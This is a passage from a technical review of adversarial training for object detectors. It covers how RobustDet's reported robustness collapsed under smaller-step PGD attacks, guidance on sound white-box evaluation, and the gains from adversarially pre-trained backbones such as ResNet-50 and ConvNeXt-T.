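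Chen and colleagues also trained a variant, OWAT, that caps the loss of each object but doesn't weight the classes. On PASCAL VOC, OWAT was slightly better than CWAT, scoring 22.9 under the classification attack. On COCO it was clearly worse, scoring 10.0 against CWAT's 14.2. They attribute the difference to most PASCAL VOC images containing few classes, which leaves little to balance.

The CWAT paper claims that its method makes robustness more even across classes, but its per-class results give this claim little support. CWAT gives each class an equal share of the attack during training, yet under the class-wise attack on PASCAL VOC, its AP50 was 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows. The gap was smaller for OWAT, which had 42.5 and 5.8.

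### RobustDet switches parameters when an image looks attacked

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) asked why adversarial training lowers detectors' clean AP so much. They suspected that one set of parameters can't work well for both clean and attacked images. To test this, they took a detector already trained with MTD, trained it for five more steps on one batch of images, and measured how the loss changed on another batch. They repeated this 3,000 times. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and vice versa.

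They also compared the gradients g₁ and g₂ that the two kinds of images produce for the parameters:

$$R = \frac{g_1^{\top} g_2}{\|g_2\|_2^2}$$

When R is near zero, the parameter updates from the two kinds of images are unrelated. When R is negative, an update that helps with one kind harms the other. In the MTD detector, R was often far from zero and was negative in some early layers.

RobustDet, which Li and colleagues call AARD, therefore gives each convolutional layer several sets of parameters, or kernels. A small network called the adversarial image discriminator looks at the image first and outputs weights π₁ to π_M that add up to 1. The layer then uses the blend

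$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\,\theta_i$$

If a layer weighted its two kernels 0.9 and 0.1, it would rely almost entirely on the first. An attacked image should produce different weights from a clean one, so the layer would process the two images with different parameters.

This makes the discriminator an obvious target, as Dong and colleagues recognised. If an attacked image gets the weights meant for clean images, it passes through parameters that have had little practice against attacks. They tried to prevent this with a triplet loss, which compares an image xᵃ with another of the same kind, xᵖ, and one of the opposite kind, xⁿ:

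$$L_{aid} = \sum \left[JS(D(x^a)\,\|\,D(x^p)) - JS(D(x^a)\,\|\,D(x^n)) + \gamma\right]_+$$

D(x) is the discriminator's list of weights, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The loss reaches zero only when the opposite kind is farther away than the same kind by at least the margin γ, which the paper sets to 0.6. With natural logarithms, JS can't exceed 0.69, so reaching zero loss requires almost complete separation.

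A second version, marked RobustDet*, adds a reconstruction module in the middle of the backbone. During training, it draws features z from a predicted normal distribution, and a decoder G tries to rebuild the clean image from them, even when the input was an attacked image. The full loss is

$$L = \beta(L_{det} + a\,L_{aid}) + b\,\|G(z) - x\|^2 + c\,L_{kld}$$

where L_kld keeps the predicted distribution from collapsing. The weights are β = 0.75, a = 3, b = 0.16 and c = 5, and this β has nothing to do with CWAT's cap.

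Dong and colleagues started RobustDet from an SSD model trained on clean images and continued training with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. On PASCAL VOC, RobustDet scored 75.4 AP50 on clean images, compared with 77.5 for the undefended model, and reached 41.5 under the classification attack and 45.2 under the regression attack. With reconstruction, the figures were 74.8, 45.9 and 49.1. On COCO, the version without reconstruction scored 36.7 on clean images and 20.6 under the classification attack, compared with 42.0 and 0.4 for the undefended model. Dong and colleagues also built versions on Faster R-CNN and on YOLOX, another one-stage detector, which reached 26.5 and 32.3 respectively under the classification attack. They reported that training took 18 hours, compared with 44 for MTD.

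If these results were right, RobustDet had raised the best AP50 under the classification attack on PASCAL VOC from MTD's 29.1 to more than 40, and had almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean images. But the comparison was uneven. The PASCAL VOC figures for CWAT match those that Chen and colleagues had obtained with ten PGD steps, while Dong and colleagues describe using a 20-step attack. The DAG scores were even harder to compare. An undefended SSD scored 0.3 under DAG in Zhang and Wang's tests, 4.9 in Dong and colleagues' and 29.1 in Chen and colleagues', so the three teams were evidently running attacks of very different strength under the same name.

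### Smaller steps broke RobustDet

Li and colleagues noticed that all of this work had tested against FGSM and against PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget. They kept the budget at 8/255 and used 20 steps, but cut the step size from 8/255 to 2/255. For RobustDet, they used the published code and trained model and changed nothing else. They trained their own detectors with MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training, each for 240 epochs (passes through the training data), starting from an SSD detector they had first trained on clean images.

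The AP50 results on PASCAL VOC, next to the original ones, were:

| Method (SSD) | Original: clean | Original: A_cls | Li: clean | Li: A_cls | Li: A_reg | Li: class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.7 | 18.3 | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

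RobustDet fell from 41.5 to 0.7 under the classification attack. An SSD detector with no defence scored 1.3 in the same test.

This result is hard to dispute because the altered images are within the budget and the detector fails on them. A mistake in the test setup, such as loading the model incorrectly, could produce the same numbers, but Li and colleagues' figure for clean images is identical to the original 75.4. That figure is for the version without reconstruction. The table omits the version with reconstruction and the ones built on Faster R-CNN and YOLOX, but they depend on the same kind of discriminator, so they probably share the weakness.

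MTD and CWAT still work, but they don't improve on plain adversarial training. Both scored within about one point of it in every column of the new test. The same happened on Faster R-CNN at a higher resolution, where plain adversarial training scored 19.0 under the classification attack, MTD 18.2 and CWAT 19.1. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

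MTD's drop from 29.1 to 19.6 cannot be attributed entirely to the smaller step, because Li and colleagues' MTD detector was a different model from Zhang and Wang's. Its clean AP50 was seven points higher, and it scored 38.1 under the regression attack, compared with 31.9 for the original. The baseline changed most. Plain adversarial training had a clean AP50 of only 38.7 in Zhang and Wang's experiment, where training started from scratch, and 54.8 when it started from a working detector. This suggests that much of MTD's original advantage came from comparison with a poorly trained baseline.

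Adversarial training on the detection loss raises AP50 under the classification attack from 1.3 to about 20, but lowers AP50 on clean images by about 21 points. Neither of the more elaborate attacks improved this trade-off. Robust pre-training of the backbone, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gave a larger improvement.

### Why the step size mattered

When PGD's step is as large as its budget, it can try very few changes to each pixel value. With a budget of 8 and a start from the clean image, the first step changes each value by +8 or −8. The next step either keeps the change at that limit or brings it back to 0, so the only possible changes are −8, 0 and 8. A step of 2 allows nine, from −8 to 8 in twos. A random start adds other possibilities, but each step is still half the width of the allowed range.

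Testing with only large attack steps is especially misleading when a defence reacts to the size of the change. Li and colleagues found that RobustDet's discriminator "worked only with large perturbation magnitudes", and that several small updates got past it easily. For example, suppose a detector's input is a single pixel value. Its ordinary parameters fail once the value has changed by 3, but the discriminator switches to robust parameters only when the change exceeds 5. An attacker limited to changes of −8, 0 and 8 never finds a failure, but one who moves in steps of 2 can reach 4, where the detector still uses its ordinary parameters and fails.

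The real attack can change 270,000 values, and many of them may end up at the limit, but the principle is probably the same. After the first large step, the discriminator already recognises an attack, and the attacker then looks for weaknesses only in the robust parameters. With small steps, the image still looks clean at first. Because the attacker computes the gradient through the whole network, including the discriminator, each step can also favour changes that keep the image looking clean.

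Researchers who study classifiers know this kind of failure well. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples that do exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls defences that rely on it problematic, because they exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples, and adds that designers can produce such defences despite their best efforts. RobustDet gave the same false confidence, although its case is slightly different because its gradients were useful to attacks that took small enough steps.

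Dong and colleagues checked whether a longer attack would do more damage, using FGSM and then PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps. They found that RobustDet held up each time and concluded that the defence generalised well. But more steps can't make up for a bad step size. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows that PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a loop, typically alternating between two points on the edge of the budget. Once it returns to a perturbation it has already tried, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same moves, so an attack caught in a loop after six steps does no better with 20 steps or 1,000.

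Croce and Hein (2020) had warned about this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, two years before RobustDet. They found that with most step sizes the loss levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. They retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 models. Among the fixed step sizes they tried, ε/4 was most often the strongest, which is why Li and colleagues considered it for detectors.

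The pattern also appears in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-generated images. *RAID* (2025) measures an attack by how much it reduces a system's ability to tell these images from real ones. With ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, the reduction was 64.8% when the step size was about a third of the budget, 57.6% when it was roughly the whole budget, and 40.1% when it was larger still. When the budget doubled to 16/255, the best step size also rose, so a step size that works at one budget may be wrong at another.

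### The original numbers are still in circulation

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the re-evaluation. The description in RobustDet's code repository, which Dong, Wei and Lin maintain, contains no correction or response. No other team seems to have published a repeat of the small-step test on RobustDet.

Other papers still treat RobustDet as a working defence. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) reports its own benchmark at a budget of 8, in which RobustDet, MTD and CWAT were among the methods with some robustness on PASCAL VOC and limited robustness on COCO. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents RobustDet as better than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images. Its main criticism is that RobustDet still scores at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, but in Li and colleagues'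 test the gap was almost 75 points.

*LipSSD* criticizes adversarial training for detectors more generally, because such training usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss and may not transfer to others. RobustDet failed when even less changed: the objective, budget, loss and number of steps stayed the same, and only the step size was different.

### What a sound white-box test needs

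The attack must be adaptive, so its gradient has to pass through any extra part of the defence, such as a discriminator or filter. Li and colleagues differentiate the final loss through the backbone and all the detection modules. A stronger attack could also add a loss term that rewards images that the discriminator classifies as clean, but this wasn't necessary against RobustDet.

No single step size is best against every defence, so testers should try several. Croce and Hein found that a step of 2ε did the most damage to some classifiers, mostly ones with masked gradients. Their Auto-PGD attack removes the need to choose a step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step whenever progress stalls, each time going back to the best perturbation found so far. It also returns the best perturbation it found, whereas simple PGD returns the last one, which may be less damaging.

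Researchers disagree about how much better an adaptive step is than a well-chosen fixed one. In Croce and Hein's tests with the cross-entropy loss, classifiers had an average robust accuracy of 54.8% against the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% against Auto-PGD. Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed-step PGD, and sometimes did worse. They also report that fixed-step PGD on ImageNet typically comes within one percentage point of a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. Fixed-step PGD is therefore a reasonable first test, provided the step is smaller than the budget.

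The attack should run until more steps stop helping. It usually fools an undefended ImageNet classifier within a few steps, with a median of three in Doldo and colleagues' experiments, but some images need thousands of steps against a well-defended model. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a recent study of detectors, makes a practical compromise by using ten steps of ε/4 in its main tests, then checking the results with up to 100 steps and with Auto-PGD. Using several random starting points also helps, since an attack that gets stuck from one may succeed from another.

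For detectors, the choice of loss matters as much as the step size. In Li and colleagues' test, plain adversarial training scored 37.7 under the regression attack and 20.7 under the classification attack, so running only the regression attack would have overestimated its robustness by 17 points. Attacking the sum of the losses isn't always enough. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found that when the gradient of one loss term dominates the others, an attack can fail even though the model shows none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Six of the 17 defended classifiers in that study had this problem. Zhang and Wang observed that a detector's loss has at least two terms of different sizes, so it makes sense to attack them separately as well as together.

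The attack's loss also determines which failures a test can reveal. The attack in *Fluently Lying* lowers the sum of the detector's confidence scores, which works well for making objects disappear but is poorly suited to testing whether an attacker could add false ones.

An attack that doesn't use the defended model's gradients helps test whether a white-box attack is strong enough. If a perturbation computed on an ordinary SSD detector hurts the defended detector more than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack isn't working properly. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks for classifiers, includes one that only queries the model, 5,000 times per image, which would take about 25 million forward passes on the PASCAL VOC test set. Li and colleagues chose not to use AutoAttack because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification.

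A thorough gradient-based test takes much less compute. Twenty steps on 4,952 images take about 99,000 forward and backward passes. Repeating this for every combination of three losses and four step sizes takes about 1.2 million, less than a third of the 4 million image passes in 240 epochs of ordinary training. Testers can then keep the most damaging perturbation for each image. The resulting AP is still only an upper bound on the worst-case AP, but it will usually be tighter than the bound from any one of the 12 attacks.

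Finally, testers need the original model. Zhang and Wang released no code, so other teams had to train their own versions of MTD. Under the classification attack, MTD scored 29.1 in the original paper, 22.1 in Chen and colleagues' paper and 19.6 in Li and colleagues'. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to stronger attacks and how much to differences in training. Dong and colleagues published both their code and their trained models, which allowed someone else to find the flaw.

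## How much does a robust backbone help?

Plain adversarial training, MTD and CWAT all started from a backbone trained only on clean images. In the paper that exposed RobustDet's weakness, Li and colleagues also tried a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, AP50 rose from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. Changing the training attack, as MTD and CWAT do, had changed AP50 under the classification attack by less than a point.

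There are two reasons to expect a robust backbone to help. A backbone trained on clean images is easy to fool, which makes it a poor starting point for the rest of the detector. Adversarial training also needs much more data than ordinary training, and detection datasets are small. A backbone can instead be adversarially trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, 77 times as many as PASCAL VOC.

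### The recipe

The method has two steps and leaves the detector's architecture unchanged:

1. Load a backbone that someone has adversarially trained on ImageNet. The PASCAL VOC tests use a public version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked images from the detection dataset, with the backbone's learning rate set to a tenth of the usual value.

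The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. A low rate for the backbone preserves what it learned on ImageNet, while the detection modules, which start from scratch, train at the normal rate. Li and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, because modern detectors such as DETR tend to use it. During training, the attack maximises the plain detection loss.

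Adversarial training on ImageNet typically uses two or three PGD steps per update, so it takes three to four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training. Developers who choose a popular backbone can avoid this by downloading adversarially trained weights for free.

### Free adversarial training

With a ten-step attack, full PGD training needs eleven forward and backward passes for every update of the detector. "Free" adversarial training, which the fast version of CWAT also uses, updates the detector and the perturbation from a single pass:

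1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the very start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and with respect to the pixels.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss.
4. Update the perturbation to raise it: δ ← clip_ε(δ + ε · sign(g)), where g is the pixel gradient.
5. Use the same batch again until it has had m turns, then load the next batch and keep δ.

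Li and colleagues set m to 4 and divide the number of passes through the data by 4, so the total number of updates stays the same as in ordinary training. A 24-epoch schedule becomes six passes over the images, with four turns for each batch. They compared several values of m with full PGD training, using Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at 8/255 (AP50):

| Training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Class-wise |
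|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Free, m = 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Full PGD, 10 steps | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

With m = 4, free training matches full PGD to within a point in every column and probably takes about a tenth of the training time. The paper lists full PGD's training time as "20×". If that means 20 standard 12-epoch schedules, a unit detector papers also use, the saving is tenfold, because free training takes two schedules. The number of passes per update, 11 for full PGD against 1 for free training, is consistent with this estimate.

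The value of m probably matters because δ still holds the previous batch's perturbation when a new batch arrives, and that perturbation does little harm to the new images. With m = 2 this happens in half of all updates, so the detector trains on many nearly harmless images and ends up more accurate but less robust. With m = 6 the detector goes through the dataset only four times.

Step 4 uses the same large step size that made earlier tests of RobustDet misleading. A large step size matters less in training, as long as the tests afterwards use small steps, as they do here.

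### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues varied the backbone's pre-training, the optimiser and the backbone's learning rate separately. The other optimiser in these runs is SGD, plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. These are some of their results for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC:

| Backbone pre-training | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
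| ImageNet, clean | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet and VOC, clean | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet and VOC, clean | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | AdamW | one fifth | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

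With SGD at the full learning rate, switching from clean to adversarial pre-training on ImageNet raises AP50 under attack from 15.7 to 29.0. This is the best evidence that the gain comes from the backbone rather than another part of the recipe.

The frozen backbone is not trained on PASCAL VOC, yet the detector scores 30.0 under attack, only about two points below the full recipe. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on ImageNet, and fine-tuning mainly recovers accuracy on clean images.

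Fine-tuning at too high a learning rate can remove nearly all of the benefit of a robust backbone. With AdamW at the usual learning rate, the robust backbone scores 21.2, barely better than a clean one. Rates between a hundredth and a tenth of the usual value work about equally well, with scores from 30.8 to 32.2, but a fifth is too high.

Longer training on detection images does not replace a robust backbone. Li and colleagues trained detectors with clean backbones for up to ten times as long, and their robustness levelled off well below the recipe's. Doubling the recipe's own training schedule doesn't help either. The paper's text describes "modest gains", but in its table, AP50 under the classification attack falls from 32.2 to 31.2 while clean AP50 rises by only 0.4.

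SSD gains less than Faster R-CNN. Plain adversarial training with the recipe raises its score from 20.7 to 25.2 under the classification attack and from 54.8 to 58.2 on clean images. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's higher input resolution, which is plausible, but the two detectors differ in many other ways. MTD and CWAT add little on top of a robust backbone, and the only visible lead is on SSD, where CWAT reaches 27.7.

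The robust detector still loses more than half of its clean AP50 under attack, so it is not safe. Its clean AP50 also remains almost 11 points below that of an undefended Faster R-CNN.

### Backbone or detection head?

On COCO, Li and colleagues used the smaller budget of 4/255 and compared three very different detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR. FCOS has a single stage and predicts boxes directly from points on the feature grid, without any default boxes. DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster. They also tried ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. Without a defence, each detector scored 61 to 62 AP50 on clean images and at most 1.4 under the classification attack. With adversarial training, the AP50 results were:

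| Detector | Backbone and its pre-training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, clean | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, adversarial | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50, clean | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50, adversarial | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
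| FCOS | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | ResNet-50, clean | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| DN-DETR | ResNet-50, adversarial | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| DN-DETR | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

Under the classification attack, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other with a robust ResNet-50 and within 0.7 points with ConvNeXt-T. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection modules, or "head".

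This looks less clear-cut under the other two attacks. Under the class-wise attack, Faster R-CNN beats FCOS by more than five points with either backbone, which is about as much as a better backbone adds. It is fairer to compare each detector's worst result over the three attacks. With ResNet-50, these results are 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, 24.0 for FCOS and 27.4 for DN-DETR. With ConvNeXt-T, they are 32.4, 30.4 and 30.9. The better backbone adds 3.5 to 6.9 points, while the choice of detector makes a difference of at most 3.4. The backbone therefore still matters more than the detector, but the margin is small for DN-DETR.

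ConvNeXt-T also improves accuracy on clean images, so it might simply be a better network. Li and colleagues could partly separate the two explanations because two public versions of ConvNeXt-T have the same architecture but different adversarial training. The next table compares each backbone's ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack with the detectors' AP50 under the classification attack.

| Backbone | ImageNet robust accuracy | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
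|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, weaker version | 44.4% | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, stronger version | 48.8% | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, each extra point of robust accuracy on ImageNet is associated with roughly half a point more AP50 under attack. DN-DETR follows this pattern less closely, but it provides the clearest comparison. Its two ConvNeXt-T versions differ by only 0.4 AP50 on clean images and by 3.1 under attack, so general quality can't explain the gain under attack.

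Li and colleagues then redesigned the detectors to shift computation from the head to the backbone. They added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and removed channels or layers from the detection modules. AP50 under the classification attack rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points with no loss of speed. Clean AP50 also rose by 1.0 to 1.2 points, so this may just be a better way to build detectors in general.

Black-box attacks give some further support, since perturbations computed on one robust detector did more damage to another with the same backbone. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T scored 36.3 against perturbations from FCOS with the same backbone, and 41.0 to 42.6 against perturbations from the three ResNet-50 detectors. For DN-DETR with ResNet-50, the difference was only about two points. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) cites work in which perturbations transferred easily between DETR variants but much less easily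 to Faster R-CNN. The detection modules evidently affect transfer too, at least if the backbones in that work were similar.

### Small objects remain the weak spot

In COCO, an object is small if it covers fewer than 32 × 32 pixels, as distant pedestrians often do. Under the classification attack, Li and colleagues' robust detectors have a COCO average of only 5.3 to 9.0 on small objects, compared with 22.2 to 32.8 on large ones.

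Li and colleagues attribute the lower AP on small objects under attack mainly to lower clean accuracy, since small objects are harder to detect even without an attack. But attacks also remove a larger share of the clean AP on small objects. With a ConvNeXt-T backbone, Faster R-CNN keeps 61% of its clean AP on large objects (28.7 of 46.8) and 38% on small ones (7.4 of 19.3). FCOS keeps 60% on large objects and 43% on small ones.

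The paper suggests that design choices meant to help with small objects, such as multi-scale features, stop working under attack. DN-DETR, which uses single-scale features, fits this idea because it keeps 53% of its clean AP on small objects, although that clean AP is lower to begin with, at 13.4.

The attacks mostly make these detectors miss objects or report objects where there is only background, and seldom make them confuse one class with another. Li and colleagues propose adversarial training aimed at small objects, and modules that better separate objects from background, but they tested neither.

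### Do perturbations grow through the layers?

Li and colleagues' explanation for the importance of the backbone is that perturbations grow as they pass through a network. If layer i can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most kᵢ, then after n layers the difference satisfies

$$\|\text{output difference}\| \le k_1 k_2 \cdots k_n \,\|\delta\|$$

If each of fifty layers can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.1, the perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 117. A robust backbone would suppress it before it gets that large.

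Growth alone doesn't explain why the early layers should matter more, because the bound is a product and halving k₁ lowers it exactly as much as halving kₙ. The explanation also requires the assumption, which Li and colleagues make, that the detection modules can hardly learn to repair badly corrupted features passed on by the backbone.

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 classifier was split into a shallow and a deep part with about the same number of parameters, and one part was adversarially trained while the other was frozen. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 38.6% after training the shallow part and 9.9% after training the deep part. Accuracy on clean images was also higher after training the shallow part, at 80.6% compared with 76.2%.

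The difference is large, but splitting the network by parameter count favours the shallow part. More than half of ResNet-50's parameters are in the last of its four stages, so a shallow part with half the parameters must contain at least the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks. The experiment therefore shows that making most of the layers robust works better than making the last few robust. A classifier's final block is also not the same as a detector's head.

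The frozen-backbone experiment on PASCAL VOC is more direct evidence, since it shows that robust features plus an adversarially trained head are nearly enough. The paper's ablation does not include the reverse test, with a frozen clean backbone and an adversarially trained head, which would help determine how much the robust backbone contributes.

A simpler explanation is the amount of data. The backbone trains on more than a million attacked images before detection training begins, while the head trains only on the detection images. If this explanation is right, robust pre-training should help less when the detection dataset is larger. On COCO, which has 118,287 training images, it adds about 7 points for Faster R-CNN under the classification attack, compared with 13 on the smaller PASCAL VOC. The budgets were different, though, so this is only weak evidence.

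### Can a detector inherit robustness without training on attacks?

*FROD* (Awais, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) tried to avoid adversarial training on detection images. It gave RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, a robust ResNet-50 backbone and trained the detector normally on clean PASCAL VOC images. The detector scored 0.6 AP50 under a ten-step classification attack at 8/255 because the normal training had erased the backbone's robustness.

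Two simple changes recovered much of the lost robustness. The standard code retrains three of the backbone's four blocks, but Awais and colleagues found that retraining at most one preserves far more of it. They also changed batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages collected during training. Detector code usually freezes these averages at their ImageNet values. Letting them adapt to the new images raised AP50 under attack from 10.2 to 20.3.

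The resulting detector, FROD, reached 67.1 on clean images, 20.2 under the classification attack and 35.8 under the regression attack, with no added training overhead. The paper says FROD "outperforms" CWAT in robustness, but its table shows CWAT ahead under the classification attack, at 22.4. The CWAT figures are also identical to those Chen and colleagues had published for SSD, so the table appears to compare two different detectors.

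A second version, FROD-DAT, adds adversarial training late in the process. It trains on clean images for 30 of the 50 epochs, then switches to images attacked with a single gradient step. Throughout, an imitation loss keeps the backbone's features close to those of a frozen robust copy:

$$L_{imi} = \sum_{l} \|f_\theta^{\,l}(x) - f_{\theta'}^{\,l}(x)\|_p$$

Here l indexes the backbone's blocks, θ is its current parameters, and θ′ is the parameters of the frozen copy. FROD-DAT scored 64.8 on clean images and 25.2 under the classification attack, and took 1.91 times as long as ordinary training. It isn't clear how much the imitation loss contributes, because the reported tests vary its weight from 0.1 to 1 but don't include zero.

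Li and colleagues agree with the FROD paper that a robust backbone helps only if later training leaves it mostly intact. They differ on whether the detector needs attacked images throughout training, and the results support using them. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, FROD-DAT scored 66.9 on clean images and 25.0 under the classification attack. Li and colleagues' recipe scored 69.7 and 32.2, against an attack with twice as many steps. The recipe's free adversarial training also takes about as much compute as ordinary training, so FROD-DAT has no compute advantage.

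### Larger backbones and current detectors

Much stronger robust backbones now exist. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on web-scale data and beat the previous record for L∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses robust versions of ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B/16, all trained at 4/255. Both papers study classifiers. If detectors kept gaining half a point of AP50 for each point on ImageNet, an 11-point improvement would add five or six points of AP50 under attack, but that trend comes from only three backbones, too few to trust it that far.

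*DINOv3* (2025) uses a large general-purpose backbone trained on clean images. It puts a 100-million-parameter detector on top of the frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone and reaches 66.1 average precision on COCO. It does equally well on COCO-O, a test set with natural changes such as drawings and bad weather. Those changes are not optimized to fool the detector, so the result provides little evidence about resistance to PGD.

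Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested smaller backbones of this kind, including an early version of DINO. They froze seven self-supervised backbones (trained without labels) and one supervised backbone inside Faster R-CNN, then attacked the detector on a pedestrian dataset. Average precision fell by 75% to 85%. A backbone that resisted attacks better on ImageNet did not reliably make a better detector, and Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the detector's overall design matters more than its backbone.

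This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but their experiments were very different. None of their eight backbones had been adversarially trained, so all were fragile and differed little in robustness. They also used T-SEA, a patch attack built to transfer between models, rather than PGD within an L∞ budget. The safest reading is that the large gain in robustness from adversarial training carries over to detection, but the small differences between ordinary backbones don't.

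Foundation models have to be trained for robustness before other models are built on them, because robustness is hard to add later. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that if a larger model keeps its image encoder frozen, adversarially training the encoder requires retraining the whole model. A detector built on a frozen backbone has a similar problem, because its head was trained on the original features.

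The recipe is harder to apply to the YOLO family, because its custom backbones have no adversarially trained versions to download. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left YOLO out of *PBCAT* for this reason, writing that adversarial training of detectors needs a robust backbone to succeed. *PBCAT* reuses the recipe and extends free training to patches. Once a robust backbone is available, the remaining training is practical. The paper reports that the original recipe takes 26 to 34 hours on COCO with eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards.

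Recent work on defending YOLO deals mostly with patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trains YOLOv10 against such patches and finds that adversarial training alone is insufficient. *AdROD* (2026) hardens a small YOLO starting from ordinary COCO weights. Neither shows what a robust backbone would do for YOLO at 4/255 or 8/255.

DETR-type detectors are in a better position because many use ResNet-50, but newer attacks target layers outside the backbone. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* disrupts the encoder's attention layers, which come after the backbone and combine information from different parts of the image. It works on the original DETR and on a newer relative with a different form of attention. Running it against a DETR with a robust backbone would be a good test of whether the backbone matters more than the head.

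Sharing robust backbones also creates a security risk. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studied 352 classifiers built on public backbones and found that knowing the backbone's weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developers built the model. A detector that follows the recipe stays close to its public backbone by design, so its owner should assume that attackers can approximate it. The PGD attacks above had full access to the model, so their AP50 figures already account for this risk.

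## Does robustness carry over to other budgets, attacks and norms?

Researchers trained and tested almost all the detectors described so far on L∞ perturbations at a single budget, either 4/255 or 8/255. A real attacker can choose a different budget, objective or norm. A detector trained at one budget usually holds up at smaller ones and weakens at larger ones. Training on one attack can leave it vulnerable to much smaller perturbations from a different attack, although training on a mix of attacks helps. The clearest evidence on norms comes from classifiers, and it suggests that robustness carries over poorly from one norm to another.

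### Smaller and larger budgets

In theory, robustness always carries over to a smaller budget. The L∞ ball of radius 4/255 lies inside the ball of radius 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation available under the smaller one. Worst-case AP therefore can't rise as the budget grows. Robustness doesn't necessarily carry over to a larger budget, since a detector could withstand every perturbation up to 8/255 and fail at 9/255.

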